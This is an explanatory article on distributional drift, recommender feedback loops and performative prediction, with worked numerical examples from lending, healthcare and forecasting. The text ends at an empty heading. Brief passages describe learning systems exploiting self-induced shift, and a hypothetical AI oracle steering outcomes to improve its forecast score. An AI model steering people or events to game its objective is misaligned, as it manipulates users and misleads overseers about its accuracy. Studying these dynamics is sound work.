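# Distributional drift after deployment and feedback loops between models and their users

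## What distributional drift is and how a deployed model can cause it

Distributional drift is a change, after training, in the probability distribution of the data that a machine-learning model receives. Such a model is a program that learns to make predictions from examples, so its accuracy depends on new cases resembling those examples. When they no longer do, a model that did well in every test can begin to fail even though nobody has changed it. The cause is often outside the model, such as a change of season or a new product on the market. But people also act on a model's predictions, as when a bank uses them to decide who gets a loan, and these actions change the data. A news site's recommender system, which selects what each person sees next, determines which articles that person can click. Those clicks then become training data for the system's next version.

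### Why a test score predicts anything

Developers usually split their examples into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they hold back to score it on cases it wasn't fitted to. Deployment data are the cases the model receives once people use it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The trick relies on the assumption that training, test and deployment cases are all independent draws from one fixed distribution. Textbooks abbreviate this assumption to "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed).

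A little notation makes clear what the assumption buys. Let x stand for the input, y for the outcome, f(x) for the model's prediction, and L(y, f(x)) for the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, define the risk of a model as its average loss under the deployment distribution, P*:

R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], where the pairs (x, y) come from P*

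Nobody can compute this average directly, because it includes cases that have not happened yet, so the average loss on the test cases serves as an estimate. If the test cases are independent draws from P*, this estimate tends to get closer to the true risk as their number grows, much as a larger random poll tends to get closer to an election result. If a model errs on 8 percent of 1,000 test cases, for example, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Introductory course notes from Princeton University also compare testing to polling, and add that the relationship a model has learnt holds only for the distribution that supplied its data. A larger test set reduces the margin of error for the risk on that distribution, but the risk on any other distribution remains unknown.

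The assumption can already be false on the day of launch. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If segments from the same person appear in both the training and test sets, the test measures how well the model handles people whose recordings helped to train it, but a clinic would want to use it on new patients. For that use, the sample size is 30, however many segments there are, and repeating the split many times only gives a stable estimate of performance on those 30 people. Drift differs in that the deployment distribution changes after the test, which may have been fair when the developers ran it.

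### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The probability that a given input occurs, P(x), can change, and so can the probability of each outcome once the input is known, P(y|x).

In a news recommender, let x describe a reader and an article, and let y record whether the reader clicks. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). For a news site, this means a change of audience. Suppose half the readers are committed partisans and half are moderates, and the model mispredicts clicks 10 percent of the time for partisans and 20 percent for moderates. The overall error rate is 15 percent. An election then brings in casual visitors until moderates make up 80 percent of the audience. The error rate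 rises to 18 percent, even though neither the model nor any individual reader's habits have changed.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now leads to a different outcome. A reader who opened every football report during a World Cup may lose interest the week after the final, but a model fitted to the earlier clicks will keep recommending match reports. The boundary between the two kinds of shift depends partly on what engineers include in x. If x includes the reader's clicks over the past week, the loss of interest in football will soon also change the inputs.

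Concept shift is the harder of the two to cope with because it may not show in the inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog" overnight. The photographs sent to an image classifier would look the same as the day before, but every label would be wrong, and nobody could detect the change without newly labelled photographs.

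The terminology is inconsistent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected half a dozen names for roughly the same idea, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and proposed formal definitions to replace them. Their definition of concept shift is stricter than the one above because it also requires P(x) to stay fixed. Others, including Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, apply the term to any change in P(y|x), which is more convenient for systems in which several things change at once. The stricter categories don't cover cases where P(x) and P(y|x) change together, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought were rare and, at the time, impossible to solve.

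A deployed model can cause that case. Dive into Deep Learning describes an imaginary lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. The lender starts to approve loans by footwear, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 90 percent of the Oxford wearers and 70 percent of the sneaker wearers would repay. After the change of shoes, P(x) is different because sneakers have vanished from the data. P(y|x) is different too, because only 80 percent of applicants in Oxfords would now repay. Footwear did predict repayment before the lender based decisions on it, but it no longer distinguishes one applicant from another.

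### Drift from outside and drift from the model itself

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for drift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes, and ran experiments on when learning systems exploit it. They contrast it with drift that would have happened anyway, such as when a model trained on summer data is used to predict car crashes on snowy winter roads.

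In an example from the same paper, a news feed's inflammatory content appeals to readers with extreme views and drives moderate ones away. The remaining readers are a different population, so the outlet's choice of content has shifted P(x). This shift can make the model appear to improve. In the numerical example above, if moderates shrink from half of the audience to a fifth, the error rate falls from 15 to 12 percent, although the model is no better at predicting anyone. Auto-induced shift can also alter P(y|x). Psychologists have found that exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate, and Krueger and colleagues presume that it also makes them more interested in such stories. If they are right, a feed that shows such stories could cause an auto-induced concept shift.

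Auto-induced shift is not bad in itself. A collision warning system works by changing its own data, since the driver brakes and the predicted crash does not occur. Krueger and colleagues judge such shift by whether it serves the system's purpose. A collision warning is meant to reduce crashes, whereas a news recommender is meant to predict the interests of its existing readers, and losing those whose interests are hard to predict does not serve that purpose. Even desirable shift complicates measurement. Engineers who scored each warning by whether a crash followed would count the most useful warnings as false alarms.

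Determining whether a deployed model caused drift requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the model. If a news site loses moderate readers in an election year, the cause may be its feed or the campaign, and visitor counts alone are not enough to tell which.

### How a recommender closes the loop

Auto-induced shift becomes a feedback loop when people use the altered data to evaluate or retrain the model. Recommenders are the standard example because they are normally retrained on users' reactions.

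Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, explains that almost every social media feed ranks content mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, like, share or keep watching. A fast first pass cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates the user's engagement with each one, in effect from how similar users responded to similar posts. LinkedIn's feed, which serves 1.2 billion members, follows this pattern, as Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. Its model predicts the probability of several actions, such as a like, a comment or a long pause over the post. The feed then orders posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, subject to some further business rules.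 Each time a member sees a post, the event can become a training example labelled with what the member did, and LinkedIn updates its ranking models with new examples every day.

In order, the steps of the loop are these:

1. The system predicts, from records of past behaviour, how likely a person is to engage with each candidate item.
2. It ranks the candidates and shows the highest. What a person actually sees is that person's exposure, which may differ a good deal from what the same person would pick out of everything available.
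3. The person responds, but only to the items on the screen.
4. The experience may change the person. Someone may pick up a new interest, lose an old one, or give up on the platform altogether. A change in what a person wants or believes is a preference shift.
5. The platform logs the responses.
6. The log becomes training data for the next version of the model, which makes the next round of predictions.

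Step 3 leaves the record incomplete. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that a missing click may mean the person had no interest in an item or never saw it. They argue that even small distortions of this kind can compound over time through the feedback loop.

Some platforms update their models much more often than once a day. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a system built by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. It joins each user action to a description of what the user saw, trains on the result immediately, and updates part of the deployed model at intervals of minutes. They justify this speed by drift, because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next and a model that learns from yesterday's clicks is already out of date. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for live-stream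 advertising at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, where a model that serves more than 400 million people a day trains continually on their requests and reactions. Frequent retraining is a sensible response to drift from outside, but it also shortens the time before the system's own choices return as training data, which can speed up the drift that the system itself causes.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and intelligibility

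The best-known worry about this loop is the filter bubble, a term from the activist Eli Pariser, who published *The Filter Bubble* in 2011. A filter bubble forms when a system personalizes what someone sees based on their past behaviour, and this narrows what they see. Pariser described two people who searched Google for "BP". One got investment news about the oil company, and the other got news of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Researchers disagree about how often platforms produce such bubbles and how much they matter.

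Echo chambers differ from filter bubbles, although people often use the terms as synonyms. De Pasquale and colleagues define echo chambers as environments in which a user encounters only beliefs or opinions that match the user's own. This definition doesn't specify a cause, so people can build an echo chamber without an algorithm by choosing like-minded friends and a newspaper that matches their views. A filter bubble requires automatic selection but need not involve opinions. For example, a feed that has narrowed to cooking videos is a filter bubble but not an echo chamber. A recommender that learns someone's politics and then shows them only content that matches would produce both.

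Intelligibility matters to the people who have to notice when a model has gone wrong. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Their example is a simple model that judges whether a passage is positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word. Even with thousands of words in the model, anyone can look up a single weight and see what would happen if that word were missing. This is a weaker requirement than being able to work out the model's whole answer in one's head. For a news feed, the corresponding question might be whether today's top story would still be there if the reader had skipped yesterday's.

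Weld and Bansal list distributional drift among their reasons for wanting intelligible models, and they mention feedback from deployment as one possible source of it. They claim that intelligibility helps users tell when a model is failing to generalize, that is, when what it learnt in training no longer applies to new cases.

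## How models lose accuracy when the world changes around them

When drift comes from outside the model, covariate shift and concept shift can both lower its accuracy. They need different repairs, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them.

Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category, is right on 95 percent of cases from group A and 70 percent from group B. At first, 90 percent of cases come from A and 10 percent from B. Later, 60 percent come from A and 40 percent from B. After that, the relationship between inputs and outcomes in group A changes, and accuracy on A drops to 85 percent.

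| Situation | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70% | 92.5% |
| After the mix changes | 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% | 85% |
| After outcomes in A change too | 0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 70% | 79% |

The first loss, of 7.5 points, is due entirely to covariate shift, since the model is as accurate on each group as it was before. The further loss of 6 points is due to concept shift.

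### Why reweighting repairs only the first loss

Reweighting makes some old cases count for more than others, so that the old data match the new mix. Each case gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by the group's old share. The weight is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, for A and 0.40/0.10, or 4, for B. With these weights, the old test data give an estimated accuracy of 85 percent, which is correct and requires no labels for new cases.

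The same weights can lead to a better model. If the developers had also tried a model that is right on 90 percent of both groups, it would have scored 90 percent on the old mix, below the original's 92.5. On the new mix it would still score 90 percent, while the original scores 85. Training on the reweighted data would favour the second model and recover 5 of the 7.5 points lost. The other 2.5 may be unrecoverable if group B is harder to predict. The method also needs enough old cases from B, because each one now counts four times and a few unusual cases can distort the result.

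Reweighting doesn't correct for the second loss. The old cases from group A have outcomes from when the model was right on 95 percent of them, so the estimate of overall accuracy stays at 85 percent while the true figure is 79. Retraining on those cases would teach the model the old relationship again, so the developers have to collect new labels. A few hundred are enough to reveal the problem, though fitting a new model usually takes more. With 400 new labeled cases from A, the developers would measure an accuracy of about 85 percent on that group, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, far below the 95 percent they expected.

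Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a procedure for banks whose credit models have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad. The bank first checks whether the decline is larger than chance would explain. It then reweights the old data to match the current mix of loan products, and then the current characteristics of borrowers. The bank treats only the remaining decline as possible deterioration of the model. Wang tested the procedure on simulated data. Its weakness is that the remaining decline includes everything the earlier steps missed, which may include data errors as well as concept shift.

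### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The speed of drift affects which data are useful for repairing a model. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* gives the example of a fraud detector trained before the pandemic, which might do badly afterwards because people shop differently. After a sudden change like this, the old data are misleading and there are hardly any new labels. Gradual drift leaves more time to respond, and regular retraining can keep up with it, but it is easier to overlook because each month looks much like the last.

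When drift recurs, as it does with the seasons, old data is worth keeping because last winter's records will be useful again next winter. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained the same neural network on either three months or a full year of weather data. Errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher in the version trained on three months. A developer who tested such a model in its best season and again half a year later could mistake an annual cycle for a permanent decline.

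### Broken pipelines that look like drift

Sometimes a model's inputs change because of a fault in the pipeline, the software that collects and prepares them, and not because the population has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. Recorded activity falls in the same way when a software error prevents the system from matching users to their listening records and it fills in zeros, but these users are listening as much as ever and are no more likely to cancel.

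If users have really lost interest, the model may need retraining, whereas the matching error has to be fixed in the pipeline. Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many departing subscribers the model catches with how often its warnings are right. When users really became less active, reweighting gave estimates with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When the researchers instead set activity to zero for a random half of the records, reweighting raised the error from 0.09 to 0.16, because it treated active listeners with false zeros as inactive people, who often cancel.

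Checking only the inputs could therefore raise the same alarm in both cases. Outcomes would help to tell the cases apart, but they often arrive late. A bank may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and it may discover a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge.

### Which kind of shift is more common

Much research on robust models focuses on covariate shift, perhaps because old labels remain useful there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, tested whether this focus matches real data. They trained models in one setting and tested them in another, using five tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as census records). Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of settings, and a change in P(y|x) was the main cause in 80 percent of them. Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

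Most of those pairs were of different places, however, and places can differ in many ways that the data don't record. If wages for the same job are higher in one state than in another, the difference will appear as concept shift in a model without a variable for local wages. In the study's one comparison over time, from 2010 to 2017, changes in P(y|x) accounted for only 13 percent of the loss. The 80 percent figure is therefore a good reason to collect some labels before using a model somewhere new, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a model used in the same place over time.

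### Experiments on ageing models

In a result that people often cite, Vela and colleagues found that 91 percent of the models they tested degraded as time passed after training. They tested 128 combinations of four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and none of the models was in use. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments by picking a random date, training on the year before it and testing on data from some time later. They then compared the later error with the error at the time of training.

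The paper gives no threshold for counting a model as degraded, so the 91 percent may include small declines. Of the 32 datasets, 15 cover airports and 11 cover shares, which makes them less informative than 32 unrelated datasets would be.

A fixed model has the same expected loss on any two samples from the same distribution, so if its average error rises and stays higher, the distribution must have changed, even if a chart of the outcome doesn't show it. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift on the grounds that errors grew even in datasets without abrupt changes. Their experiments do show that some models lose much less accuracy than others under the same drift. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years.

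*Drift Happens* (2026) suggests a reason for such differences. In a comparison of neural networks on three datasets covering long periods, the features that most improved accuracy within the training period were also the first to become less useful. Networks that relied on coarser features from earlier, more general training were less accurate at the start but declined more steadily.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that accuracy can also fall because the later data is harder for any model to predict. One way to check is to train a new model on recent data and see whether it does better than the old one.

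### Deployed models in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a famous case of a model that did worse in use than its developer had reported, but it is poor evidence of drift. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, released the model in 2018 to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which pooled three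 outside studies with over 900,000 patients and arrived at 0.65.

The Michigan researchers had no earlier score from the same hospital to compare with the 0.63, so the model may have been this weak there from the start. They and Epic also measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not what matters to patients.

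Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alarms remained common, with only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients having sepsis at a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so one hospital's cutoff could be badly wrong at another. The new alerts may also have led clinicians to order more of the tests and antibiotics that help define a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate. By August 2025, 95 organizations used the second version, while more than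 100 still used the original.

A much better test of change over time comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, whose Care Assessment Needs algorithm estimates each patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the algorithm's original formula to records from 2016 to 2020, with about 5.5 million veterans in each year, and compared the scores with what happened the following spring. Of the veterans in the top tenth by risk, 18.3 percent had the predicted outcome at the start of the study and 14.3 percent at the end, which corresponds to 18,288 more false alarms. The study found no significant decline between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Most of the changes in patients' data came with the pandemic.

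The algorithm's overall accuracy and AUROC stayed stable throughout. The share of all veterans who were hospitalized or died fell by about a fifth, from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, and the share of warnings that were correct fell by about as much. The algorithm always flags the tenth of patients it ranks as highest risk, and this group still included about 48 percent of those who were later hospitalized or died. This suggests that most of the extra false alarms came from the drop in hospitalizations and deaths, and that the algorithm ranked patients about as well as before.

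Why the number fell is less clear. People may have avoided hospitals during the pandemic, making patients with the same records less likely to be admitted. That would be concept shift, but Kolla and colleagues did not measure changes in how outcomes depended on inputs. They found that 19 inputs had shifted, including visits and hospital stays, but removing the inputs they suspected and retraining the algorithm did not reduce the decline. The study also does not show whether the algorithm contributed. The Veterans Health Administration uses the scores to plan care, which may have kept some high-risk patients out of hospital and made good predictions look wrong, as with collision warnings.

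### Credit models

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on loans that the US lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6 percent for the 2013 loans and 23.3 percent for the 2016 loans. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, though never very well, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.66. But their predicted probabilities were now off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, which matters to a lender that uses them to set interest rates.

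The researchers removed most of this error by shifting every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the average prediction matched the actual default rate in 2016. The average error fell to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. The correction requires only enough new outcomes to estimate one number. Training new models on the 2016 loans brought little further benefit, raising AUROC by about 0.013. Smaller changes in P(y|x) could still have gone unnoticed. When Shoeibi and colleagues artificially altered outcomes to test their method, it responded clearly only to the largest change, and only with one of the three types of model.

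Borrowers may not even have become riskier. The dataset leaves out loans that were unresolved at the time of collection. A loan can default within months but may take years to be repaid, so defaults could be overrepresented among the recent loans in the data. LendingClub may also have changed the mix of borrowers through its own approval decisions. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the available data are not enough to distinguish between such explanations.

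### Language models with fixed weights

A language model's answers can get worse even when its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. One reason is that the questions change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how existing users change their habits and new ones arrive from other places and backgrounds. If early users mostly ask about programming, which a model handles well, and later users ask more about local law, which it handles badly, its average accuracy falls even though its accuracy on each topic stays the same. To study such shifts, the researchers divided a million real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by date, user group and region.

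In logs like these, a few heavy users who start or stop sending requests with the same long opening could look like a change in what the public wants from a chatbot. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations and found that 39 percent began with a long opening repeated word for word in other conversations, such as instructions to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The ten most common openings made up over 15 percent.

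The right answer to the same question can also change over time, which is called concept shift. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines and found that they knew newer guidelines less often than older ones. Accuracy declined roughly linearly as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. The researchers suspect that older guidelines appear more often in the training text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites a similar finding that eight models often gave outdated medical answers. A model can therefore be out of date when it is first deployed, and it becomes more outdated as guidelines change.

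Not every test shows such a decline. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that, across a 26-month period, eight leading models did no worse on questions from research papers that appeared after their training data ended. A language model had written these questions. When the researchers had a model reword questions from other tests where accuracy did fall after that date, the decline disappeared, even though the answers were the same. Some apparent ageing may therefore depend on how testers phrase their questions. This makes a falling test score a less reliable measure of how fast knowledge goes out of date, though a model still won't know a new guideline it has never encountered.

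Records of prompts also don't show why users' questions changed. The people in WildChat used several OpenAI models and could learn from experience what a chatbot was good at. If someone stops asking for legal advice after a few bad answers, the model has changed the distribution of questions, but the log looks the same as it would if that person no longer needed the advice.

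## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*. He reasoned that a forecast that comes from an authority and reaches many people will change what they do, and this will change the outcome. If a central bank predicts a recession, for example, firms may cut their spending and bring it on, or the government may cut taxes and prevent it. Auto-induced shift is the same effect, with a model making the prediction instead of an economist. The mathematics that grew out of the dispute over his claim now helps explain what happens when engineers retrain a deployed model on data that the model has changed.

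### A published forecast that comes true

The best-known replies to Morgenstern are *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year. Let p be the published forecast and r(p) the outcome that follows, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if r(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of r. A fixed point must exist if r is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

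If the forecast p and the outcome r(p) are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, then at least one forecast is correct. At p = 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1, it cannot be higher. The difference r(p) − p therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct.

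Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if the forecast were 50 percent, and each additional point in the forecast lowers the result by a quarter of a point because some supporters stay home. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60 percent, the candidate will win 57.5 percent. A forecast of 57.5 percent would lead to a result of about 58.1 percent, and a forecast of exactly 58 percent would be correct.

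The proof doesn't establish how voters will react, so the pollster can't use it to work out which forecast to publish. There may also be several correct forecasts. For example, a forecast that nobody will withdraw their savings from a bank could come true, and so could a forecast that everybody will.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* tries to refute Simon's use of the theorem. The theorem's assumption of continuity can be challenged. Votes come in whole numbers, but this matters little if one more predicted vote changes only a few real ones, because some forecast will then be right to within a few votes. Large jumps in how voters respond to a forecast are a more serious problem. If supporters turn out in force and deliver 52 percent whenever the forecast is 50 or lower, but relax and deliver 48 percent whenever it is higher, every possible forecast is wrong. Jordan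 (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank charges an applicant more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Unlike an economic forecast, a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may respond by changing their inputs as well as their outcomes.

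The central concept is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers learned in training. The map can represent covariate shift, concept shift or both. It leaves out drift that the model doesn't cause, and in the basic version it does not depend on history, so the same model always produces the same distribution.

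The usual definition of risk averages a model's loss over one fixed distribution. Performative risk averages it over the distribution that the model's own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[L(z; θ)], where each case z = (x, y) comes from D(θ)

Changing θ now changes both the predictions and the data on which they are scored, which leads to two definitions of a good model. A model is performatively optimal if no available model has a lower PR(θ). It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. When predictions have no influence on the data, D(θ) is the same for every θ and the two definitions coincide. Otherwise, neither property guarantees the other.

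The sensitivity, ε, describes how strongly the data respond to changes in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure the gap between two distributions with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some amount never moves the distribution by more than ε times that amount.

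### When retraining settles down

Suppose an app for runners shows all its users the same forecast, θ, of how many hours they will run next week. The users partly follow it, and the hours they run have a mean of 1 + 0.5θ. The loss is half the squared error, so the best fit to any set of data is its mean. If the app starts with a forecast of 0, users run 1 hour on average, and retraining changes the forecast to 1. Users then run 1.5 hours on average, so the next forecast is 1.5, and the one after that is 1.75. The forecasts converge to 2, where the forecast equals the mean.

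If users respond more strongly, with a mean of 1 + 1.2θ, the same procedure gives 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on without limit. A stable forecast still exists mathematically, at −5 hours, but retraining from any other value moves the forecast further away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition that separates the two cases. It depends on two properties of the loss:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere, as a function of the parameters, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. This gives every dataset a single, clearly defined best model.
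- It is β-smooth if moving a data point by some distance changes the slope of the loss by at most β times that distance. This keeps small changes in the data from having large effects on training.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the running example, γ and β are both 1, so the condition becomes ε < 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance to the stable forecast halves each round, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. With ε = 1.2, it grows by a fifth each round.

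The proof compares what happens after deploying two models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the best fit to the data from deploying θ, so retraining replaces θ with G(θ).

1. On the data from φ, the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum.
2. On the data from θ, the slope at the same point may not be zero. But the two distributions are at most ε|θ − φ| apart, so smoothness limits the slope to βε|θ − φ|.
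3. By strong convexity, the slope on the data from θ grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, G(θ). A slope of at most βε|θ − φ| therefore means that G(φ) is within (εβ/γ)|θ − φ| of G(θ).

One round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point and that repeated retraining converges to it. Unlike the 1954 argument, this one also gives a way to find the fixed point without knowing in advance how people will respond.

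### Why a biased forecast can win

In the running app, suppose that higher forecasts also make users more alike, so that the variance of their hours is 1 − 0.1θ. Retraining follows the same path as before because the best fit is still the mean. The performative risk is now half the sum of the squared bias and the variance:

PR(θ) = ½[(1 − 0.5θ)² + 1 − 0.1θ]

| Forecast θ | Mean hours | Variance | Performative risk |
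|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.575 |
| 2 (stable) | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| 2.2 (optimal) | 2.1 | 0.78 | 0.395 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.475 |

The stable forecast of 2 is right on average. The forecast of 2.2 is too high by 0.1, but it makes people more predictable, which lowers the risk by more than the bias raises it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, the performative risk of θ has two parts:

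PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Learning means making this part small by fitting current data well. The part in brackets is the change in loss from moving people to a new distribution, and steering means making it as negative as possible. For a switch from 2 to 2.2, the first part is 0.420, which is worse than the present loss of 0.400. The second part is −0.025, a reduction of 0.015 from users moving towards the new forecast and 0.010 from the smaller variance. The total is 0.395.

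An engineer who looked only at current data would never find this improvement. On the data that a forecast of 2 produces, every other forecast does worse, and a larger test set would only confirm this more precisely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because data collected there give no reason to change the model, even if a better one exists. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking for stability requires data from only one deployment, whereas checking for optimality requires comparing every possible model on the data it would itself produce.

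Retraining on data gathered at the optimum, however, can move the model away from it. If the app forecasts 2.2, users run for 2.1 hours on average, so retraining changes the forecast to 2.1. The estimated risk is 0.390, but the actual risk after the switch is 0.396. The next round gives 2.05 and a risk of 0.398, and the process ends at 2 with a risk of 0.400. Each update improves the fit to the latest data but makes the deployed model slightly worse.

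In this example the fall in variance is an assumption, but for yes-or-no outcomes it follows from the arithmetic. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at one half, so a forecaster gains by pushing events towards certainty. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70 percent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent, the stable forecast is about 72.2 percent, which exactly matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 75 percent, although heads then comes up only 72.5 percent of the time. Its squared error averages 0.2000, against 0.2006 for the stable forecast.

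Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters who cannot influence events get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The coin example shows that this guarantee fails when forecasters can influence the outcome. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson discuss the same problem for a hypothetical AI oracle that maximizes such a score while its forecasts influence the world. A reader commenting on an earlier post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, suggested that this might explain human overconfidence, since confidence can increase the chance of success. This explanation is a guess, but the situation it describes has the same structure as the coin example.

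The stable model's excess risk depends on how predictions change the data. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that, with a squared loss, the stable and optimal models are identical if predictions change only the mean. If each unit increase in θ changes the mean by μ and the standard deviation by σ, the stable model's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)². With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the excess is 4 percent. With σ = 0.5 it is 100 percent, so retraining would converge smoothly to a model with twice the lowest possible risk.

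Perdomo and colleagues give a more reassuring result for weak feedback. If the loss is strongly convex and moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most K, every stable model is within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one. So when predictions have little influence on the data, retraining ends up near the optimum, and steering the data would gain little.

### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

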